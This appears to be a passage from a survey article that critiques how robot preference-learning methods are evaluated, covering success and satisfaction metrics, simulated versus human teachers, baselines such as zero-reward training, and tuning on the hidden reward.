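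The intervention rate measures the human labour that goes into training, which is a large part of the cost on a real robot. But it also depends on the operator, since a more patient one would step in less often even if the robot behaved the same way. Interventions can also make the success rate harder to interpret. For Insertion, the PACT paper reports a success rate of 90% and an intervention rate of 32.5% after 30 minutes of training. If the operator could still take over during the episodes used to calculate the success rate, some of the successes may have depended on human help.

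Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, measure human intervention separately from success by tracking interventions during training and then testing the finished policies without human help. Their method treats interventions as preferences and learns how much weight to give them in each situation. They tested it on three tasks with a real arm: pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag. An image classifier trained to recognize completed tasks scored each attempt as a success or failure.

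OHP-RL succeeded in 70% of attempts at pushing the ball, compared with 46% for SILRI, the next best method. With the sandbag, OHP-RL succeeded in 68% and SILRI in 66%. Neither the PACT paper nor the OHP-RL paper states in its text how many test attempts its rates are based on. All of the OHP-RL rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 attempts per task. In that case, OHP-RL's lead with the sandbag would be a single attempt.

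A further test with the sandbag shows how much the operator's habits matter. In the main experiment, the operator moved the arm back near its intended path. When the operator instead moved it to a safe area, SILRI's success fell from 66% to 30% and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. Two methods could easily differ by that much because they had different operators, or one operator who treated them differently.

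### What a yes-or-no score leaves out

Three methods pressed the bell in 100% of attempts, so success rate cannot distinguish them. Mo's group wanted the arm to come down from above because a knock from the side can tip the bell over. Without preference information, the policy tended toward quick contact and often moved sideways near the bell. Such an attempt still counts as a success if the arm presses the bell. The paper illustrates the difference with drawings of the arm's path, but a count of sideways contacts would have been stronger evidence.

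Completion time adds some information. OHP-RL took 2.4 seconds on average to press the bell and SILRI took 3.7. But a fast policy isn't necessarily a careful one, since a policy that rushes at the bell from the side would also be fast. The averages also seem to cover only successful attempts, because a method that never pressed the bell has no time listed. As with crossing times in navigation, a method that fails more often can look faster. On the ball task, SILRI averaged 4.5 seconds and succeeded in 46% of attempts, while OHP-RL averaged 6.3 seconds and succeeded in 70%.

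*EMPIRIC* (2026) warns that including the failures does not solve this, because failed runs can end early. The "run time" in the PACT paper is training time, which averaged 63.0 minutes compared with 80.7 for HIL-SERL.

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance between the gripper's start and end points divided by the distance the gripper travels, a ratio similar to the one in SPL. Liu and colleagues use it to check whether PACT finds the bad parts of a training episode, not to score finished policies. In Insertion, the parts that PACT marked as bad averaged 0.471 and the rest 0.577. In Press, the averages were much closer, at 0.521 and 0.530. Like SPL, the measure penalizes necessary detours, such as in Assembly, where the arm has to lift the part off one peg before lowering it onto the next.

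A yes-or-no score also gives no credit for partial progress. In the Assembly task, a robot that lifts the part, carries it across and just misses the peg scores the same as one that never touches the part. *EmbodiExp* (2026) states the usual rule that completing some of the subgoals does not count as success. One alternative is to report how much of the task the robot completed. Joshi's group does this for four-legged robots on obstacle courses, scoring them by the share of waypoints they reach.

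### Following a particular person's wishes

Suppose Ana wants mugs placed on the table with the handle facing out, and Ben wants the handle facing in. If success only requires the mug to be on the table, a robot that always turns the handle out succeeds every time for both of them, and so does a robot that ignores their preferences. More test episodes would not reveal the difference between these robots, because the success condition does not include the handle's direction.

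*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by scoring the task and the preference separately. Its benchmark builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and has 37 individual preferences. Some concern motion, such as keeping away from a certain object, and others concern skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle. Others concern a user profile. For example, if the user wants to protect table surfaces, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

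Each episode gets a preference label *d* of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. For motion, a program calculates it from the arm's path. For skills, it checks key positions and has a vision-language model look at images, and for profiles it records which objects the robot used. The satisfaction score over N episodes is

satisfaction = (1/N) × sum of (success × *d*)

where success is 1 or 0, so a failed task adds nothing. If 80 of 100 episodes succeed, 40 of them with a label of 1 and 40 with a label of 1/4, the satisfaction score is (40 + 10) / 100, or 50%.

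The researchers tested π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They gave it the task and the preference in words, both before and after training it on demonstrations that followed the preferences.

| Preference | Success, untrained | Satisfaction, untrained | Success, trained | Satisfaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
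| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% |

Training lowered the robot's success rate on the skill tasks from 100% to 78.9%, but satisfaction tripled because nearly all of the remaining successes now followed the preference. Reporting only success would suggest that the training just made the robot worse at these tasks.

The satisfaction score is also ambiguous. A score of 25% could mean that a quarter of the episodes followed the preference fully, or that every episode got a label of 1/4. The second reading seems more likely for the untrained model, because its satisfaction score is almost exactly a quarter of its success rate for both motion and skill. The paper's overall satisfaction score for this model, 37.9%, is higher than all three category scores, so it cannot be their average.

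LIBERO-PeRM tests whether a robot can follow a stated preference, but not whether it can infer an unstated one from a person's choices, which is the main purpose of preference learning. Li and colleagues also leave out preferences that change over time or that a program cannot measure. Fifteen people rated the plausibility of the preferences at 8.35 out of 10 on average, but the benchmark has not yet been studied with a physical robot serving the people whose preferences it is supposed to follow.

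## Who supplies the preferences and judges the robot?

Many preference-learning experiments use the true reward both to generate a simulated teacher's preferences and to score the trained policy. This tests whether a method can recover a known reward from comparisons, but not whether people would make the same comparisons. Some results change considerably when people replace the simulated teacher.

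### How a simulated teacher answers

A widely used set of simulated teachers comes from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with two walking tasks and two Meta-World tasks. The program adds up the true rewards in each clip and chooses between the clips with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × R(A)) / (exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with an extra number, β, that sets how reliable the teacher is. In the corridor with *b* = 2, waiting returns 2.2 points more than driving straight on. A teacher with β = 1 prefers waiting 90% of the time, one with β = 0.5 prefers it 75% of the time, and one with β = 0 picks at random. As β grows, the probability that the teacher picks the clip with the higher return approaches 100%.

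A second number, γ, makes the teacher short-sighted by giving later steps more weight. The teacher multiplies each step's reward by γ once for every step remaining in the clip. At γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two thirds of the weight, so a near miss at the start hardly affects the teacher's preference.

The benchmark uses six teachers, five of which depart from the perfect one in a single respect:

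| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true return |
| Stoc | Picks by the formula with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Picks the better clip, then reverses the answer 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Picks the clip with the higher return at γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips have very low returns |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their returns are close |

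Because rewards differ in size between tasks, the thresholds for Skip and Equal scale with the reward the current policy earns. If the policy earns 500 points in 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 25, and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 2.5. But Lee's group set Stoc's β to 1 in every task, so Stoc's reliability varies with the size of the rewards and would differ between Meta-World's two versions.

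### What imperfect answers do to the scores

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method by Christiano's team. PEBBLE first has the robot explore without any reward, and later recalculates the rewards of all its past experience whenever the learned reward changes. For the walking tasks, the score is the trained policy's true return divided by the true return of a policy trained on the true reward. If the first policy earns 450 points and the second earns 600, the score is 0.75. For the Meta-World tasks, the score is the success rate.

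The paper charts the scores, each based on ten training runs. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal. They often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which give wrong answers at random. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most tasks, with the widest margins in manipulation.

On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal produced better results than Oracle, the perfect teacher. This is probably because Oracle prefers one clip even when both show failures or are nearly identical, so the learned reward gives too much weight to trivial differences.

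Lee's group also tried the correction for human error that Christiano's team had used, which assumes that one answer in ten is random. It barely helped on the easier walking task with 500 answers from the Mistake teacher. A random answer is right half the time, so the correction allows for only 5% wrong answers, but the Mistake teacher gives 10%. A correction that matched the teacher might have helped more.

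Researchers still use this kind of noise. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests its method on simulated users with differing preferences and alters 16% or 28% of their labels in the way B-Pref proposed.

### What a simulated teacher can and cannot test

If a robot trained on a simulated teacher's answers earns 95% of the reward it would earn if trained on the true reward, the method has recovered most of what mattered in that reward from simple comparisons, and nobody can dispute the reference answer. Researchers can also give every method the same teacher and vary the teacher's errors one kind at a time, which is impossible with people.

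Simulated teachers also save human time. PEBBLE's largest budget on Meta-World was 20,000 answers per training run. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano's team measured, a person would need 17 to 28 hours for a single run. Lee's group did ten runs for each result, and online methods need new answers in every run.

The effort of collecting human answers is a much weaker objection to using them for offline methods, since one set of answers can serve every method in a comparison. *Preference Transformer* (2023) collected between 100 and 1,000 answers per dataset. Collection took ten minutes or less for most datasets and one to two hours for the slowest. The researchers used the same answers to train three kinds of reward function, with eight runs of each.

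Experiments with a simulated teacher cannot show whether its labels resemble people's judgments. Its designers choose what errors it makes, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single variant matches real human behaviour. For example, a person who dislikes jerky movement will consistently choose the smoother clip. If the true reward that the program uses to compare clips ignores smoothness, no value of β and no error rate will reproduce that consistent preference.

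### Do people give the same answers?

Human and synthetic labels differ fairly often. *MENTOR* (2024) reports a disparity of 10% to 20% between them. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot. Each clip's true return was shown above it as a tiebreaker, but when the clip with the higher return looked clumsy or indirect, most volunteers chose the other one. Seeing the returns probably moved uncertain answers towards the true reward, so people who could not see them might disagree with it more.

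Disagreement does not always harm training. Christiano and colleagues found that human answers were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient on most of their simulated robots. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers did clearly better, even when performance was measured by the true reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. But each human result came from a single training run, while each of the program's results was an average of five runs, and one of the researchers gave the answers on two of the tasks.

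MENTOR's tests also support using simulated teachers. Robots learned at similar speeds from human and synthetic labels on a pushing task and a navigation task, and the researchers concluded that synthetic labels could replace human ones in their other experiments.

Preference Transformer reports contrary evidence. Its reward function scores each step using the steps before it, while the standard kind scores each step on its own. The standard kind did worse with human labels than with a program's labels on some tasks, including walking and hopping, while the new kind did well with both. With human labels, the new kind averaged 83.7 on these tasks and the standard kind 62.4, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. However, one of the four datasets accounts for 86% of that gap. On that dataset, the standard kind averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3 between runs, so the new kind's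 lead is less certain than the averages suggest.

The researchers served as the human teachers in this study. They often disagreed with the scripted teacher even though they had designed the study, partly because they considered which way the robot was heading in a maze, which the scripted teacher's reward did not include. They concluded that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading and that benchmarks like B-Pref may not be enough.

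Learning from human labels is not always harder than learning from a program's labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that an existing method, which combines the Preference Transformer reward with the offline algorithm CQL, did much worse with a program's labels than with human ones.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its method, VOTP, with scripted and human labels on seven datasets. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. On the four Meta-World tasks, where four people without robotics experience supplied the human labels, the scores differed by less than two points. (Two of those tasks have identical scripted results, 57.6 ± 5.4, so one may be a copying error.) But on one walking dataset, the score fell from 108.1 with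 scripted labels to 90.8 with human labels. All three kinds of reward function in Preference Transformer scored between 108 and 110 on that dataset with human labels, so the drop may be due to how VOTP uses the labels.

These comparisons share a weakness in scoring the human-trained robot by the benchmark's reward or success condition. If people prefer a smooth clip with a lower true return, a robot that learns this preference correctly will lose points. A lower score with human labels can therefore mean either that the method learned badly or that it learned what people wanted.

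Two other papers try to reduce the mismatch between people's choices and the formulas used to model them. *DAPPER* (2025) uses a simulated annotator, but first tests with human participants how well the annotator's formula explains their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead trains people to choose by the formula that the learner assumes. This could make the labels easier to learn from, but the training must not change what people say they want.

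### Do demonstrations from programs mislead too?

Research on learning from demonstrations has the same problem, because the demonstrations often come from a policy trained on the true reward. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices in methods similar to the classifier-based one by Fu's group. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, because the best design differed between the two.

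One such choice is how to turn the classifier's output into a reward. Let D be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. Fu's group used ln(D) − ln(1 − D) as the reward, and an older alternative is −ln(1 − D). Both give about 4.6 when D is 0.99, but when D is 0.01, Fu's version gives −4.6 and the older one almost zero. Fu's version worked best with artificial demonstrations, and the older one worked best with human demonstrations.

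Orsini and colleagues suspect that the harsher penalty hurts because the robot cannot match human demonstrations exactly. People pause to think, and in these recordings they decided when the task was finished, whereas the robot always had exactly 200 steps. This may also explain why giving the classifier the expert's actions as well as the resulting positions usually helped with artificial demonstrations and hurt with human ones.

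The human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, and the researchers warn against drawing general conclusions from them. Some of the hammering demonstrations had low returns and may have been failures. Still, the two tasks show that a ranking of methods based on artificial demonstrations does not always hold for human ones.

In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) compared demonstrations from a program they wrote with human demonstrations. The program uses the exact positions of simulated objects to plan grasps and movements, and a language model revises the plan after failures. They trained one copy of π0.5 on 50 successful program demonstrations per task and another on 50 human demonstrations per task, with the same training budget. Across 29 LIBERO tasks, the copy trained on program demonstrations succeeded in 56.7% of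 attempts, and the copy trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 97.7%. Every demonstration had completed its task, so success alone was a poor guide to how useful a demonstration would be for training.

Further reinforcement learning on task success raised the first copy to 96.0% and left the second at 97.4%. Reporting only these final rates would hide most of the difference between the demonstrations. Both copies also practised during this stage from the starting positions used in the test, so these rates may be higher than they would be from new positions.

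### Asking people to judge the robot

People can judge the finished robot as well as train it. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) tested a method called DemPref this way. DemPref uses demonstrations to narrow down the possible reward weights, then asks the person to compare movements chosen to narrow them further.

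Fifteen participants each trained a Fetch robot's arm with two systems, in varying order. The arm had to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. One system used IRL with five demonstrations, and the other used DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts so that a simulated user would get similarly close to the true reward with either system.

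For each participant, the researchers trained a policy on each learned reward in simulation, then ran it three times on the physical arm with the block in a new position. The participants rated each robot on seven-point scales and answered two comparison questions. They thought DemPref's robot did the task better and would rather use DemPref for a similar task (p = 0.0201 for both). Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each comparison, or about 11 minutes over 15 comparisons.

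The systems were supposed to be evenly matched for a simulated user, but real users struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. IRL also often put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the block was closer to the robot in the test, some of the IRL robots did not try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues expect better features and more varied training layouts to fix this, so the study does not show that comparisons are always better than demonstrations.

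The ratings also reflect more than the robot's behaviour. Participants rated how easy each system was to train, so they must have known which robot came from which system. A frustrating hour with the keyboard could have lowered their ratings of the IRL robot. The researchers also told participants what the robot should do, so the ratings are closer to measuring success on an assigned task than whether the robot learned what the participants themselves wanted.

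A blind comparison keeps judges from knowing which method produced each behaviour. Preference Transformer used one, but the judges were still the researchers. RoboArena, a project that ranks robot policies, also has people compare two policies side by side.

A second study of DemPref found that results from simulated users can predict an advantage for real ones. Bıyık and colleagues compared two methods of choosing the questions. The original method selects questions whose answers would rule out many possible rewards, but it can show two identical movements. The new method also accounts for whether a person could tell the movements apart. Simulated users made fewer wrong choices with the new questions, and real participants then found them significantly easier in two simulated tasks and with the Fetch arm (p < 0.005).

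### How the screen changes the answer

The same person may answer differently depending on how they see the robot. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people pairs of routes that a simulated robot took past a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality (VR), in a video from above, and in a video from the standing person's viewpoint, for 2,325 answers in total.

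Participants gave the same answer in two different interfaces only 67% to 69% of the time. When their answers differed, they tended to choose shorter, straighter routes on video and routes that kept more distance from the person in VR. But nobody judged the same pair twice in the same interface, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the interface and how much from ordinary inconsistency. Someone who picks their usual favourite 81% of the time in any interface would also give the same answer twice only 69% of the time.

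The researchers trained one reward function on the answers from each interface. They combined it with a hand-written navigation reward, giving the learned part a weight of 0.2 and the hand-written part 0.8. The baseline used only the hand-written reward. Each policy drove 1,000 simulated routes:

| Measure | VR | Video from above | First-person video | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
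| Collision | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Timeout | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Average closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Average path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |

de Heuvel and colleagues say that the VR policy has the best balance between efficiency and safety. It does keep 8 centimetres further from the person than the baseline, but it collided 58 times, compared with 52 for the baseline. A difference of six collisions in 1,000 routes could easily be chance. The collision rates also reveal little about the participants' preferences, because the researchers had removed all routes with collisions before showing them to anyone. What the policies learned about collisions came mainly from the hand-written reward.

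People preferred shorter routes on video than in VR, yet the policy trained on first-person video took the longest routes. Something in the reward fitting or the policy training may have outweighed the preferences. Participants preferred VR as an interface, and 81% ranked it the most useful for rating the robot. However, the researchers scored the finished policies only in simulation, so they did not test whether people would feel more comfortable with the extra 8 centimetres.

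## Which baselines make a comparison informative?

Baselines help show whether a robot succeeds because the method learned what people want. A robot that succeeds in 85% of episodes after training on a learned reward might have reached 84% with no reward at all. In offline experiments, one of the simplest and most useful baselines is to give every recorded step a reward of zero and train as usual. On many popular datasets, this works about as well as training on the true reward.

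### What each baseline tests

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | How much performance is lost by having to learn the reward? |
| Training on a zero or constant reward | Does the task need a reward at all? |
| Behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions | Does the method add anything to its data? |
| Filtered cloning, which copies only successful attempts | Does it add anything to knowing which attempts succeeded? |
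| Another reward learner, such as PEBBLE | Is this way of learning a reward better than an older one? |
| A method without an explicit reward, such as Inverse Preference Learning | Does a separate reward function help? |

Suppose training on the true reward gives 90% success in the corridor and training on the learned reward gives 85%. If training on a zero reward gives 30%, the learned reward improves success by 55 percentage points, compared with 60 for the true reward. If training on a zero reward gives 84%, the learned reward improves success by only one point, compared with six for the true reward.

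Training on a learned reward can give better results than training on the true reward, although researchers often treat the true-reward result as a ceiling. A learned reward did slightly better in Christiano's tests, and the gap can be much larger. Hejna and Sadigh compared methods on hopper-medium-expert, a set of recordings of a simulated one-legged robot. The offline algorithm IQL averaged 73.6 points with the true reward and 103.0 with a standard reward function fitted to human comparisons. The true-reward runs had a standard deviation of 41.5 points, so training probably went badly in some of them.

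Cloning can outperform methods that learn from preferences. *PAWS* tested it on ten Meta-World tasks, where it succeeded in 46.2% of attempts with a dataset of 50 comparisons, and three of the five rival preference-learning methods did worse. With 500 comparisons, cloning reached 57.3% even though it ignores them, presumably because a dataset with more comparisons also contains more recorded clips to copy. The simpler version of the PAWS method rose from 50.8% to 78.3% with the same increase in data, so up to 11 of those 27.5 points may come from the extra recordings.

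Whether a separate reward function helps can depend on the number of labels, so testing only one number can mislead. Hejna and Sadigh used a program to label the comparisons for Meta-World's button-pressing task. With 500 labels, IQL with a separate reward function succeeded in 66.0% of tests, and Inverse Preference Learning, which has no separate reward function, succeeded in 53.3%. With 4,000 labels, the figures were 78.3% and 90.2%.

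### Tasks that hardly need a reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked whether D4RL, a popular collection of offline datasets, is suitable for testing learned rewards. They replaced all the rewards in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies as usual. Then they scored those policies by the true reward. Their measure of how much the reward matters is

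degradation = max(T − B, 0) / (T − W) × 100%

T is the return after training on the true reward. B and W are the best and worst returns among three uninformative baselines: training on the average reward, training on zero reward, and acting at random. A high value means that performance drops when the reward is uninformative, which is necessary for testing reward learning. The researchers required a value above 20%.

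| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |

The maze2d-umaze task passes because a ball has to reach a fixed goal in a small maze, but the recordings show it heading for random places, so without a reward you can't tell from the data where the goal is. In halfcheetah-medium, a simulated two-legged robot has to run forward. This task fails because the recordings come from a policy that already runs fairly well.

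Only five of the 17 datasets met the researchers' requirement, one of them barely, at 20.0%. Six had a degradation of zero. The kitchen results are less certain because the paper rounds those scores to one decimal place. On one kitchen dataset, the average reward scored higher than the true reward (0.5 compared with 0.3). The formula should therefore give zero, but the paper lists 16.7%.

The difference between the two datasets in the table affects how to read a learned reward's score. Shin and colleagues also trained policies on rewards learned from a program's comparisons, and reported the results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 100. Their preferred method scored 103.0 on halfcheetah-medium and 93.5 on maze2d-umaze. The maze result is much stronger evidence that the method learned something, because a constant reward scores about 97 on halfcheetah-medium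 and about 13 on maze2d-umaze on the same scale.

The algorithm in these tests, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), shows how a policy can do well without a reward. AWR copies recorded actions but gives each one a weight:

weight = exp((R − V) / c)

AWR weights each recorded action by exp((R − V)/c), where R is the return that followed the action, V is AWR's estimate of the return from that situation, and c is a constant. If every reward is zero, R and V are zero and every weight is exp(0), or 1. AWR then copies all recorded actions equally, which is behaviour cloning. If the recordings show good behaviour, the policy behaves well.

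Low degradation can also mean that the algorithm failed to use the true reward. On halfcheetah recordings from an expert policy, AWR scored 467.8 with the true reward, far below its 4,096.0 on the medium recordings. It scored 511.1 with the average reward, so the degradation is zero. A better algorithm might have gained more from the true reward.

One way around the problem is to ask for behaviour that the recordings don't contain, so that copying them can't produce it. Shin's group took recordings of a robot moving between random points in an open area and used one researcher's preferences to teach it to circle the area counter-clockwise. No recording showed a complete circle. They also recorded a cart moving at random with a pole attached. The pole was upright and in view for 23 of 200 steps on average in the recordings, and for 111 steps after training on preferences for balancing.

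### The survival instinct

A policy trained on a wrong reward can even outperform behavior cloning. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. Besides the true reward, they used three wrong ones: zero for every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several datasets, policies trained on the wrong rewards clearly outperformed cloning, and a few outperformed policies trained on the true reward.

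Part of the explanation is that many offline algorithms are pessimistic. Because they cannot try an action to see what happens, they assign low values to actions that might lead to situations absent from the recordings. Over a long episode, the policy therefore learns to stay in familiar situations, a tendency the researchers call the survival instinct. The other part is bias in the recordings. The survival instinct produces good behaviour when the recordings are biased so that staying in familiar situations means doing the task well.

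The hopper recordings have this bias because they stop when the robot falls over. Robots that hop well produce long recordings, and in the medium dataset the score is almost proportional to the length. A pessimistic policy avoids falling because the data contain nothing after a fall. Similarly, if recordings of the corridor stopped at every collision, a pessimistic robot might learn to avoid people even if the learned *b* had the wrong sign. Its low collision rate would then result from how the researchers collected the data.

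The effect mostly disappeared on halfcheetah. All of its recordings last 1,000 steps, so length carries no information, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. The effect was also weaker in hopper recordings from many different policies. There are many ways to stay within such varied data, and the algorithm needs a good reward to choose between them. The effect also depended on the algorithm. On walker2d, a two-legged walking task, CQL almost always failed with wrong rewards, while the more pessimistic ATAC and PSPI often did well. A wrong-reward baseline is therefore only informative about a learned reward if both use the same offline algorithm.

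The results on 15 Meta-World tasks are more relevant to robot arms. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 attempts by a program written to solve it and 100 attempts in which they added random noise to the program's actions. Successful attempts ended with a completion signal, while failed ones timed out after 500 steps. ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally matched or beat cloning on new goals, even though the random and reversed rewards usually gave the long failures higher totals than the successes. Cloning often did better than training on the true reward. If a preference-learning method did equally well on such data, the result would be little evidence of the quality of its reward.

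Safety can also come from the data. In another experiment, the researchers removed all unsafe steps from a set of recordings and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting policies were mostly safe, even though their rewards included no term for safety.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting results with wrong rewards alongside the usual ones, and propose a measure of how much the data help:

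data bias = J / (J − L)

J is the best achievable return and L is the lowest return from training on the three wrong rewards. If J is 100, the bias is 5 when L is 80 and 1.25 when L is 20. A high bias means that even a reversed reward leads to good behaviour, so the dataset can't be used to tell good rewards from bad ones. The problem mainly affects offline learning. A robot that learns online has no fixed recordings to stay close to, so a wrong reward usually does much more damage.

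### Matching data and labels

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of using baselines to isolate different explanations. In its method, FPL, people judge which of two recordings is better on each of several criteria, such as speed, care or quality of placement. In some tasks, people choose the criteria themselves. The reward model scores a recording separately on each criterion, and the policy receives these scores as part of its instructions. At test time, the researchers use high scores in the instructions.

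FPL was tested with a real Franka arm on four tasks: setting a table, putting toast on a plate, folding shorts, and placing a cube in a chosen bowl.

| Method | What it learns from | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The original recordings | 0.31 |
| Filtered cloning | The original recordings and successful new attempts | 0.37 |
| Single preference, matched by pairs | One overall judgment for each pair that FPL used | 0.33 |
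| Single preference, matched by comparisons | About as many overall judgments as FPL has labels | 0.34 |
| FPL | Several judgments per pair | 0.75 |

Filtered cloning, which copies the robot's successful attempts, controls for the extra attempts the robot makes during training. If these attempts explained FPL's lead, filtered cloning should have matched most of that lead, but it gained only 6 points over ordinary cloning.

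The single-preference methods train the policy in the same way as FPL, but annotators judge only which recording is better overall. Giving both methods the same number of pairs controls for how much robot behaviour the annotators compared. For the toast task, both had 295 pairs, but these produced 1,477 labels for FPL and 295 for the single-preference method, so FPL's lead could come from having more labels. Matching the number of comparisons instead tests this explanation. With 1,492 overall judgments for the toast task, the single-preference policy succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 70% for FPL.

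Torne and colleagues think overall judgments are too ambiguous. One recording might show the robot handling the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another shows it using a spatula but dropping the toast. Two annotators could disagree about which is better overall while agreeing about which is more hygienic and which drops the toast.

Neither match equalizes human effort. An overall judgment took about 1.85 times as long as one FPL label, because an annotator can give several FPL labels after watching a pair once. With five labels per pair, FPL took about 2.7 times as much human time as the baseline matched by pairs, and about half as much as the one matched by comparisons. For the shorts task, the researchers did not have the resources for a full match. They collected 1,336 overall judgments, while FPL had up to ten labels for each of 239 pairs. They say labeling for the baseline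 still took them longer than labeling for FPL.

The cube task inflates FPL's average lead. The researchers can direct FPL's policy to one of three bowls by requesting a high score for that bowl, but the baselines apparently can't take this instruction. Their success rates of 0.19 to 0.43 are close to the one third expected from choosing a bowl at random. Without this task, FPL averages 0.73 and filtered cloning 0.40, which reduces the lead from 38 points to 33. The table-setting scores also seem to include partial credit, since FPL's 0.94 is not a possible success rate over 20 attempts.

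FPL's advantage was much smaller in a simulated task where two objects had to be placed in the right containers in the right order. FPL succeeded in 84% of attempts (standard error 9 points), and the single-preference method with the same number of comparisons succeeded in 79% (standard error 6 points).

Another baseline in this task used the same kind of reward model as FPL but trained the policy differently. It averaged the scores for the different respects and used the result to weight the recorded actions, much as AWR does. It succeeded in only 18% of attempts, while the same kind of reward model with FPL's policy training reached 84%, so the low success rate alone isn't evidence of a poor reward model.

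### Unequal knowledge and tuning

Two methods can have the same number of labels and still start with different knowledge. *Residual Reward Models* adds a reward learned from preferences to a prior reward that exists before training. The prior can be a hand-written formula, a function written by GPT-5, or a reward learned from 50 demonstrations. The main baseline, PEBBLE, has the same preference budget but no prior. The versions with a prior learned faster, so prior knowledge is useful when it is available. But the hand-written prior for the arm tasks already rewards the robot for moving its gripper to the object and the object to the goal, steps that PEBBLE has to learn from comparisons.

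A fairer baseline would use the same prior in a different way. The paper tests one on Meta-World's button-pressing task. Starting from a reward learned from demonstrations and adjusting the whole reward with preferences led to about 20% success, while keeping that reward fixed and learning a correction to it led to 100%. This is better evidence for the method than the comparison with PEBBLE, although it covers only one task.

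Tuning can make an even larger difference. Hejna and Sadigh built their own version of the standard kind of reward function, tuned it carefully, and also trained it on random sections of the labeled clips. On the hopper dataset that accounts for most of Preference Transformer's lead, their version averaged 70.2, compared with 11.6 for the original.

In the paper that introduced Inverse Preference Learning, retuning the standard method raised its average score across eight human-labeled datasets from 67.6 to 83.7. That put it ahead of both Inverse Preference Learning and Preference Transformer, described there as state-of-the-art, which each averaged 79.2. Preference Transformer might also have improved with more tuning, since its scores were taken from its original paper. Inverse Preference Learning was more consistent than the retuned method, with an average standard deviation between runs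 of 4.8 points compared with 8.2.

### Tuning on the hidden reward

Every method has settings to choose, such as the size of the network and when to stop training. If researchers choose the settings that give the highest true return or success rate, the learner benefits from information it isn't supposed to have. People who need preference learning because no true reward exists couldn't choose settings this way, and if one did exist, they could train on it directly.

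Suppose a policy succeeds in 60%, 75%, 65% and 50% of tests at four points during training. A paper that reports the peak gives 75%, but a user who trains to the end gets 50%. The user could find the best point by testing the robot at each one and having a person judge the attempts, but a fair comparison should count those judgments as part of the label budget, since they are also human feedback.

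For every method, *PAWS* averages the success rate over eight neighboring test points, with 25 attempts at each, and reports the highest average. The averaging removes some lucky spikes, but the rule still favors methods whose performance rises and then falls. Hejna and Sadigh report final scores in their main test, where Inverse Preference Learning often peaked before the end of training. They note that stopping early would have put it ahead of Preference Transformer on one more dataset. In their Meta-World tests, they report the best point in training instead.

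The main setting of the PAWS method is the share of the data that has a substantial effect on the policy. The researchers fixed it at 10% for all Meta-World tasks, which prevents separate tuning for each task. But they also tested values from 5% to 50% on three of the test tasks, and 10% had the highest success rate with 500 preference comparisons. If these results led them to choose 10%, they chose the setting using true success rates. With 50 preference comparisons, a larger share worked better, so keeping 10% put PAWS at a disadvantage there.

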